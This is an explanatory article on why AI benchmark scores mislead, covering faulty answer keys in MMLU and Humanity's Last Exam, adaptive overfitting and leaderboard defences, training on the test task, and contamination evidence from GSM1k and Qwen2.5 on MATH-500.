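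Scoring only the items on which the formats agree can also change a comparison between models. Wang tested TAPEX and TAPAS, two older models built for tables. On the whole dataset, TAPEX scored 43.5% by exact match and the smaller version of TAPAS scored 23.7%. On the items where the gold query's result strictly matched the stored answer, TAPEX scored 44.2% and TAPAS 7.4%, so TAPEX's lead grew from about 20 points to 37. Those items may also contain different kinds of question, so formatting may not fully explain the change.

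Tolerant rules that accept partial matches can pass wrong answers, such as "12" when the gold answer is "2012". Execution accuracy can both pass wrong queries and fail right ones. It passed the faulty sorting of lap times, but on seven of the Spider items it failed any query that did not remove quotation marks from the result, even though the questions did not require removing them. Coding benchmarks score programs by running tests, and faulty tests have caused similar problems in SWE-bench Verified.

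### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Question-answering benchmarks have had the same problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU by hand to create MMLU-Redux, and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. More than half of the virology questions they checked had errors. An overall error rate of 6.5% matters little when models score 50%, but when a model scores 90%, faulty questions could account for more than half of its failures.

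The successors to MMLU have harder questions, which makes their answer keys harder to check. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the exam, describe the process together with the contributors in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tested each question on several leading models and could submit it for review only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. Human reviewers then narrowed these down, but they did not have to verify every solution in full.

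This filter keeps a larger share of the questions with wrong answer keys than of the sound ones. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to about 21% before a reviewer sees them.

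The makers of Humanity's Last Exam ran a public bug bounty after its release. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports that they removed all the errors participants had correctly flagged before finalizing the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. That summer FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, reported that published literature contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

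FutureHouse criticised a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically noble.

The makers replied with lower figures. Experts disagreed with the recorded answer in an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, and in about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question that at least one reviewer disputed raised the second figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The makers argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the answer, and that some answers rest on unpublished laboratory experience. They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

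These are fair objections to counting every dissent as an error. But they also conflict with the exam's requirement that answers be unambiguous, and even at the lower figure, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85% if the experts who disagreed were right. A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the gold answer, and is told not to solve the problem or argue for another answer. This keeps the grading consistent, but a correct reply gets no credit when the key is wrong.

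In a larger review in February 2026, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts and several AI models check all 2,500 items, with in-house experts making the final decisions. They confirmed 668 items, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of revisions overstates the number of wrong keys because some revised items had only a faulty explanation, which does not affect the score.

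One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question is what fraction of the draft should be accepted when the same model does both. The original answer was "less than 1", because on real hardware rounding differs slightly between drafting and checking. The corrected answer is exactly 1, as the theory requires. The original answer can reasonably be defended, so it can be hard to tell an error from a disagreement over what the question means.

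Zhai and colleagues tested leading models of the time on both versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer had changed.

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
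| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points. For most of them, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed items, which implies that those items made up roughly a quarter of the test. That is well above the makers' 15.4%, though the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to propose repairs, which may have biased some of the new answers towards those that models tend to produce. All the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than the other models.

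Unlike on BIRD, the corrections did not change the order of the models, except to break a tie. The seven models' original scores spanned 20 points, and the corrections raised them all by similar amounts. On the changed items alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Errors are least likely to change a ranking when the gaps between models are wide and the errors lower every model's score about equally, and neither condition is likely to hold among leading models near a false ceiling.

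HLE's developers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, that researchers can switch to when models approach what the developers call the "noise ceiling" of the original. Corrections alone may not raise that ceiling to 100%. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 items, more than a quarter of the exam, and when a model's answer to one of these differs from the key, either the model or the annotator may be wrong.

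## Repeated tuning against a public test set

Even a large benchmark with an error-free answer key can overstate a system's ability if developers chose that system by its scores on the same items. This is adaptive overfitting, a gain due to luck on one particular test. It can happen without anyone seeing a test question or its answer, because each score reveals a little about the hidden key.

A team might change a training setting, see its score rise from 81.2% to 81.5%, keep the change and try another. On a 1,000-question test, that gain is three questions and may be luck, but the luck can add up over a hundred such decisions. Research communities do this collectively. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that each published model carries some information about the test set and that newer models inherit it, so a team can overfit to a test it has run only once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions,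 and actions* (2021) describes the ideal as a test set that stays in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

### How much the scores give away

If developers fix all their systems before seeing any scores, testing many of them does little harm. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for k such systems and n test items. The probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

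ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

which is of order √(log k / n). With 2,000 items, the margin is 3.0 points for one system, 4.9 points for 400 and 6.6 points for a million.

The formula no longer applies once someone designs a system after seeing earlier scores. The error can then be on the order of √(k / n), which grows with the square root of k instead of its logarithm. Blum and Hardt prove this with an attack on a test that has two possible answers per item, as TabFact does. The attack below is slightly stronger than theirs and uses 2,000 items and 400 submissions.

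1. The attacker submits 400 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Each gets about 1,000 items right, give or take √2,000 / 2 = 22.
2. The attacker keeps every sheet that scored at least half and flips all the answers on the others. A sheet with 980 correct answers becomes one with 1,020.
3. Every sheet now has at least half its answers right. The average surplus is √(2/π) × 22.4, or about 18 items, so a sheet is right on any given item with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) = 50.9%.
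4. For each item, the attacker submits the answer that most of the 400 sheets give. On average 203.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the correct answer wins the vote about 64% of the time.

The final sheet scores about Φ( √(2k / πn) ), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Here that is Φ(0.357), or 64%, and with 1,600 submissions it would be 76%. Blum and Hardt's attacker discards the below-average sheets instead of flipping them, so it uses only half the information and scores about 60%.

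The attacker has learned nothing about the subject and would still score 50% on new items. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, yet it does far better than the best of the 400 random sheets, which would score about 53%. Rounding the published scores is a weak defence, because the attack works as long as the rounding error stays below about 1/√n, which is 2.2 points here. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, was rounding to five decimal places.

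### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the best published score by more than a step size the organiser has chosen, for example two points. It rounds each published score to the nearest multiple of that step. If a submission doesn't beat the best score by enough, the developer sees the old best again and can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

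This removes nearly all the feedback for the coin-flipping attacker. The first random sheet might appear as 50%. About one sheet in 27 exceeds 52%, so the published best soon rises, but the next sheet to raise it must exceed 54%, and there is only a 7% chance that any of the 400 will score that high. The attacker usually learns two or three numbers instead of 400. More generally, a score that rises in steps of two points can rise only about 50 times, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt use this limit to prove that the error of the published best is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), even against an attacker who adapts every submission. This bound again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, and they show that no leaderboard can do better than √(log k / n).

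A fixed step can hide real improvements, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step from the data. It requires a new system to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference in their scores. They ran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, apart from a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant.

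The reusable holdout, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, uses a different signal. The developer has free access to a training set, while an algorithm called Thresholdout guards a second set, the holdout. For each system the developer asks about, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the system's average score on both sets.
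2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as one point, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit off a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a system scores 91% on the training set and 90.6% on the holdout, the developer would usually see "91%". If it scored 84% on the holdout, the developer might see 84.3% and would use up one unit of a limited allowance. The noise in that answer comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. Here it limits how much any single holdout item influences the answers, so a developer can't fit a system to particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number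 of questions a developer can safely ask can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the developer's systems overfit to the training set only a limited number of times.

Both methods work only if the organiser keeps the answers secret and controls what developers see. That is possible for BIRD and SQuAD, whose makers hold back the test sets. Anyone can download the answers to GSM8K and MMLU and compute exact scores as often as they like.

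### Old benchmarks, new items

To find out how much adaptive overfitting has actually occurred, researchers build a new test by the same procedure and run the old systems on it. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the change in a system's score into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptive overfitting + difference in difficulty + sampling noise

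A lower score on new test items does not by itself prove overfitting, because the new items may be harder. Comparing earlier and later systems helps distinguish the two causes. Later systems have had more chances to adapt to the old test, so if overfitting were driving progress, their scores would keep rising on the old items but level off on the new ones.

Scores fell by 11 to 14% on a rebuilt ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15% on a rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new images rather than to repeated tuning. Models' new scores rose with their old scores, close to a straight line, instead of levelling off.

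Kaggle competitions remove the difference in difficulty almost entirely, because Kaggle splits each hidden test set at random. The public part supplies the leaderboard scores during the contest, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores matched closely. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four competitions showed systematic gaps of about one point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

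The same four competitions showed some traces of adaptation. The gaps between public and private scores were hardest to explain by chance among the top 10% of submissions and easiest among each team's first attempts, as overfitting would produce. However, the largest of these test sets has more than a million items, so even a tiny gap can be statistically detectable. Most of the competitions with large gaps had obvious defects. Roelofs and colleagues mention one with recordings from only seven people and another with 90 public test items.

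*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites this study as evidence that public leaderboards predict the final order of competitors. But Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out rank changes because teams with nearly equal scores can trade many places by chance. Their result is better evidence for the accuracy of the scores than for the ranking of competitors.

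For language, the best evidence comes from SQuAD. Miller and colleagues drew new articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages, using text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. They hired workers to write questions with the same interface and instructions, then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions, as originally submitted. They repeated the procedure with *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The table gives F1 scores for some of the systems and for the researchers, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

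| System | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the originals by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 for 95% of the systems. XLNet kept first place. XLNet-123 fell from second to fourth, but its score was within 0.1 points of XLNet's, well inside the margin of error. The Jenga system fell from 62nd to 71st, one of the larger changes in rank in Miller and colleagues' main comparison.

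Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 0.92 points on the new one, so a small amount of overfitting is possible. But the human score fell by 2.7 points, the same as XLNet's, and the humans had not been tuned to the old test. Slightly harder or noisier questions are the simpler explanation. Miller and colleagues also compared scores on the hidden test set with scores on the development set, which has public answers and which developers use heavily to choose between versions. The scores agreed for all but three systems, which had trained directly on the development set.

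Switching to other sources of text lowered scores far more than four years of test-set reuse did. Systems lost an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while humans lost at most 3.0. Systems that were better on SQuAD were generally better on the new sources too. On Amazon, each additional SQuAD point corresponded to 1.36 points, because weak systems lost the most. XLNet, the SQuAD leader, was an exception. It lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times* and fell to fifth place on Amazon. Its lead on Wikipedia was real, but another system would have been a better choice for searching product reviews.

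### Why ordinary tuning does so little harm

Rebuilt test sets show the combined effect of years of research. Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of a single round of tuning by training 36,000 small models on two image or signal benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 models of the same type, each with randomly chosen settings such as learning rate and number of training steps. They then compared the test score of the model that did best on a validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set.

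Choosing models on the test set raised scores for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points, about half the run-to-run variation in a model's score. On MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, it was 1.0 to 1.6 points, about equal to the run-to-run variation. The top-ranked model type never changed, and only two adjacent pairs swapped places in the rankings, one on MRPC and one on a grammar task. The CIFAR-10 advantage vanished when Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen models on a separately collected set of images.

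They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. This is safe only when everyone does it. On MRPC, DeBERTa-v3-small scored 86.23% and RoBERTa-base 85.96% when both used settings chosen on the validation set. RoBERTa-base scored 87.13% with settings chosen on the test set, so it would have ranked first if only its developers had tuned that way. The experiment also covers only 30 random tries per run. A patient team that bases each try on the last, or a community that does so for years, could overfit more.

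The effect may be mild for more than one reason. In about 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same settings won on both sets, so looking at the test scores gained nothing. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), as Fregonara and colleagues recount, offers a broader explanation. Models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so chance produces smaller gaps between their scores. If two models each have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated mistakes, they disagree on about 360 of 2,000 items, and chance typically puts one ahead by 0.95 points. If they disagree on only 40 items, the typical lead from chance is 0.3 points.

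*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a reused test is harder to overfit when it has many answer classes. Scoring random guesses is an efficient way to learn about the answers to a true-or-false test, but it would reveal little about GSM8K's answers because a random number would almost never match one.

Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation based on habit. Researchers often use a test set only to check whether their latest system is well above the previous best, and ignore small differences. They are then applying the Ladder by hand, so its guarantee applies without special software. This explanation assumes that everyone agrees on which system is the best so far.

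### Many criteria, many winners

Language-model leaderboards often report scores for many tasks, along with cost or safety, and users weigh these criteria differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study leaderboards that must identify the best system under any weighting of the criteria. Suppose three systems arrive in order, scoring 90% and 10%, 60% and 60%, and 10% and 90% on two tasks. The second becomes the best when both tasks count equally, and the third becomes the best for someone who cares only about the second task. On a leaderboard with one overall score, the third system would have set no record and revealed nothing.

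Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test items even the best possible leaderboard needs to stay accurate through k submissions:

- With any fixed number of criteria, the required number grows in proportion to log k.
- Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, it grows in proportion to √k.

If the number of submissions rises from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, but √k becomes about 32 times as large. Since log k is small, relatively few criteria are enough to cause the faster growth. Here √k describes the number of test items needed even with the best possible safeguards, whereas √(k / n) in the coin-flipping attack was the error of a leaderboard that publishes every score. The √k requirement still applies if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only the winner under each weighting.

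The proof concerns the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also built an attack on archived results from four language-model leaderboards. They took two models that tended to fail on different questions and created thousands of routers, which send each question to one model or the other at random. The attacker kept the routers that scored well and combined them by majority vote into a final router. A trial produced a false winner if the final router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on items held out from the attack.

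They compared two ways to restrict feedback. The first was to publish an overall score only when it set a new record. The second was to publish a router's scores on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, overall records only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
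| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The high rates in the third column show that announcing only records is not enough if a record can be tiny. When Allouah and Duchi applied the Ladder's principle by requiring an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate for overall records fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. The rate for task scores fell only to 66.8%, because a router could still qualify by improving under some other weighting.

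Ordinary developers don't submit 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal work. But their result weakens one reason for optimism. Single-score benchmarks, which ImageNet and SQuAD nearly are, were protected by developers' habit of checking new models only against the current best. That habit may protect a leaderboard with ten task scores much less.

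### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a benchmark score by training a model on material that resembles the benchmark's questions, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams before a test on MMLU. This method, called training on the test task, uses no test items and no feedback from the test. Unlike the gains from adaptive overfitting, the improvement persists on new questions of the same kind, so a rebuilt test set, such as the GSM1k counterpart to GSM8K, would not remove it. Hardt warned that the problem arises when comparing models that have had different amounts of this training.

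Repeated tuning against a benchmark can overlap with training on material that resembles it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks. This favours text that resembles the test, even if nobody intends to include it. Other developers, including Qwen's, deliberately added question-and-answer material. Reports of these practices became common from late 2023.

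Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided 56 base models, which had not yet gone through fine-tuning as assistants, into those trained before and after November 2023. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare old and new models that had used the same amount of computing power in training, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is computing power, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

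They then trained all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage of the newer models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal, in some cases from the level of guessing, while newer ones gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar data.

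After the extra training, models trained with more compute still scored higher, and the equation fitted the scores more closely than before, so the training had not hidden real differences by pushing every model to the same level. As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some of the older models. Those models outscored the other older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once both groups received the same further training.

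Memorised test questions could also have favoured the newer models. To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed the format of the questions. The usual method for ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the same options as A, B, C and D, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, they made the opposite change and removed the list, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' lead probably came mostly from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

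The extra training changed which developer appears to be ahead. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models beat both Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computing power, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same curve. Across all the models, the apparent progress since November 2023 at equal computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

The newer models may still be an improvement despite these results. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different today, although the newer study of reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MathQA found a similar levelling. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents needs to know how the candidates compare after equal training. If it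 will use the model as delivered, on questions like the benchmark's, the original scores are the better guide.

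## Contamination by test questions in the training data

Contamination differs from practice on similar questions because it exposes the model to the test's own questions or answers. Any gain from recalling them disappears on a new set of questions. The exposure can happen during training, or during the test itself if the model can search online.

### How a table question leaks

The Olympics question from WikiTableQuestions, "Which years have the most participating countries?", could reach a model in five forms.

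- *The item with its answer.* Someone copies the benchmark's files to a public code repository, and a developer's web scrape picks up the table, the question and the gold answer, "2008, 2012", together. The model can then answer without reading the table.
- *The item without its answer.* A web page shows only the table and the question. The model has no answer to recall, but the wording is familiar. The leak becomes more serious if the developer has another model answer scraped questions and trains on the results.
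- *A paraphrase.* A trivia site asks when the largest number of nations competed, and gives the two years.
- *The source table alone.* The model has read the Wikipedia article that the table comes from, but never the question.
- *An answer found during the test.* The model searches the web for the question and lands on a page that hosts the benchmark.

Table benchmarks can hardly avoid the fourth form of contamination. WikiTableQuestions and TabFact both took their tables from Wikipedia, which is a standard part of training data. A model that remembers that 204 nations competed at the 2008 Beijing Olympics can answer a lookup question about that number without the table. The answer is correct and reflects real knowledge, but the score is then weak evidence of how well the model would read a company's unpublished accounts.

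A benchmark's own training set can also contain paraphrases of its test questions. In 2020 Patrick Lewis, Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel examined three sets of open-domain questions, which ask for general knowledge and supply no passage to read. They found that 60 to 70% of the test answers also appeared in the training sets, and about 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate there. Every system they tried did far worse on questions without such overlap. A program that found the most similar training question and repeated its answer beat one of the neural models. Outsiders can rarely measure this overlap for today's language models, because the training text is enormous and usually secret.

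### Detection methods

Developers with access to the training data can search it for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a test item, and they commonly delete the documents that match. This search misses paraphrases, and a search for 13-word runs cannot match a seven-word question like the Olympics one. It can also miss a table that is in HTML in one place and CSV in the other, because the two versions share few long runs of text. The search can also produce false positives, for instance when the training data contains a Wikipedia passage used in SQuAD but not the questions about it.

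A canary string is a unique random code that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. But someone who copies a single question to a forum usually doesn't copy the code with it, and the filter works only if developers apply it.

People without access to the training data can check for contamination by giving the model the first part of a test question and asking it to continue. If the model reproduces a long, hard-to-guess ending word for word, that is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. Failure to reproduce the ending is much weaker evidence that the question was absent, because a model can learn something from a text without being able to recite it.

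Another test uses the order of the benchmark's items. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the items in their published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the benchmark's file, each order is equally likely to receive the highest probability, so the published order would rank first only one time in 100. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and it can miss contamination when the items appeared separately on different pages in the training data.

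Finally, testers can alter a value, for example by changing 204 to 187 in the Beijing row, and ask how many nations competed there. A model that answers 204 is drawing on memory. But it could have learned the number from Wikipedia, so testers can't tell from the answer whether it saw the benchmark. Altered items can also be harder than the originals or contradict themselves, which lowers scores for reasons unrelated to memory. GSM-Symbolic applies the same idea to arithmetic by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems.

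### Exposure and its effect on the score

A model that has seen half of a test may still gain little from it. If it has seen a share q of the items, the resulting inflation of its score is

inflation = q × (a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is its accuracy on those items and a₀ is the accuracy it would have had on them without exposure. Suppose two models have each seen half the items. For a weak model, exposure lifts accuracy on them from 40% to 60%, which adds 10 points to the total score. A strong model goes from 95% to 98% and gains only 1.5 points. Contamination can therefore change a ranking even when all the models have seen the same items.

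Completion tests, order tests and n-gram searches provide evidence about q. Estimating a₀ requires comparing the model's original score with another, such as its score on new items of equal difficulty or on the same items with the leak closed.

Anthropic corrected its scores for leaked answers on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. The company blocked the leaking pages and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For its best single agent, the company found three further cases and counted them as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections came to 0.24 points, but counting all 11 of the team's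 flagged answers as wrong would have lowered its score by about 0.9 points. The corrections cover only the leaks that the check caught.

### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of contamination on GSM8K scores using a comparable set of new problems. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, and kept the remaining 1,205 problems private.

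The comparison depends on GSM1k and GSM8K being equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets, but they solve so few of these problems that their scores are weak evidence of equal difficulty.

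The most affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 8. A consistent drop across a model family is more informative than a small drop in one model. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency more weakly. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored much lower on GSM1k. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on the new questions.

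A drop on new items could also come from repeated tuning against the old ones. To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This supports contamination as one cause, but the correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation (0.6² = 0.36). A model can also assign the text a high probability because it trained on many problems in a similar style.

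The leading models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The inflation formula also supports this explanation, since a model that solves 95% of new problems cannot gain more than 5 points from memory.

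Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, and it scored 6 points lower on GSM1k. But it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is more than 25 times larger.

### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models became the usual choice for research on training models to reason, and many of those studies measured progress on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models had already memorized those problems.

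One problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly, reasoned through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text.

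| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks contain problems newer than the models, and the ability disappears on them, so Qwen is not simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end. Models can sometimes guess a short ending, however. When the researchers cut off only the last fifth of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, although neither can have seen them.

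Exposure to test questions also let models answer them without seeing the full problem. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate on LiveMathBench was 2.0%. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

A month earlier, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the same benchmark, MATH-500, even when its answers were rewarded at random during training. The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the rest, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model started at 49.4% and improved with every worse reward that Shao and colleagues substituted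 for the correct one.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. The test's age also mattered. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from rewards assigned by coin flip and 15.3 from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, rewards other than the correct one changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so these small changes are noisy.

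A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the gain. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of each word fragment. With a 20% limit, a fragment with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the limit takes effect. A fragment at 0.85 would have a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random updates push probabilities both up and down, but the limit restrains the less likely fragments more, so the model drifts towards what it already tended to write.

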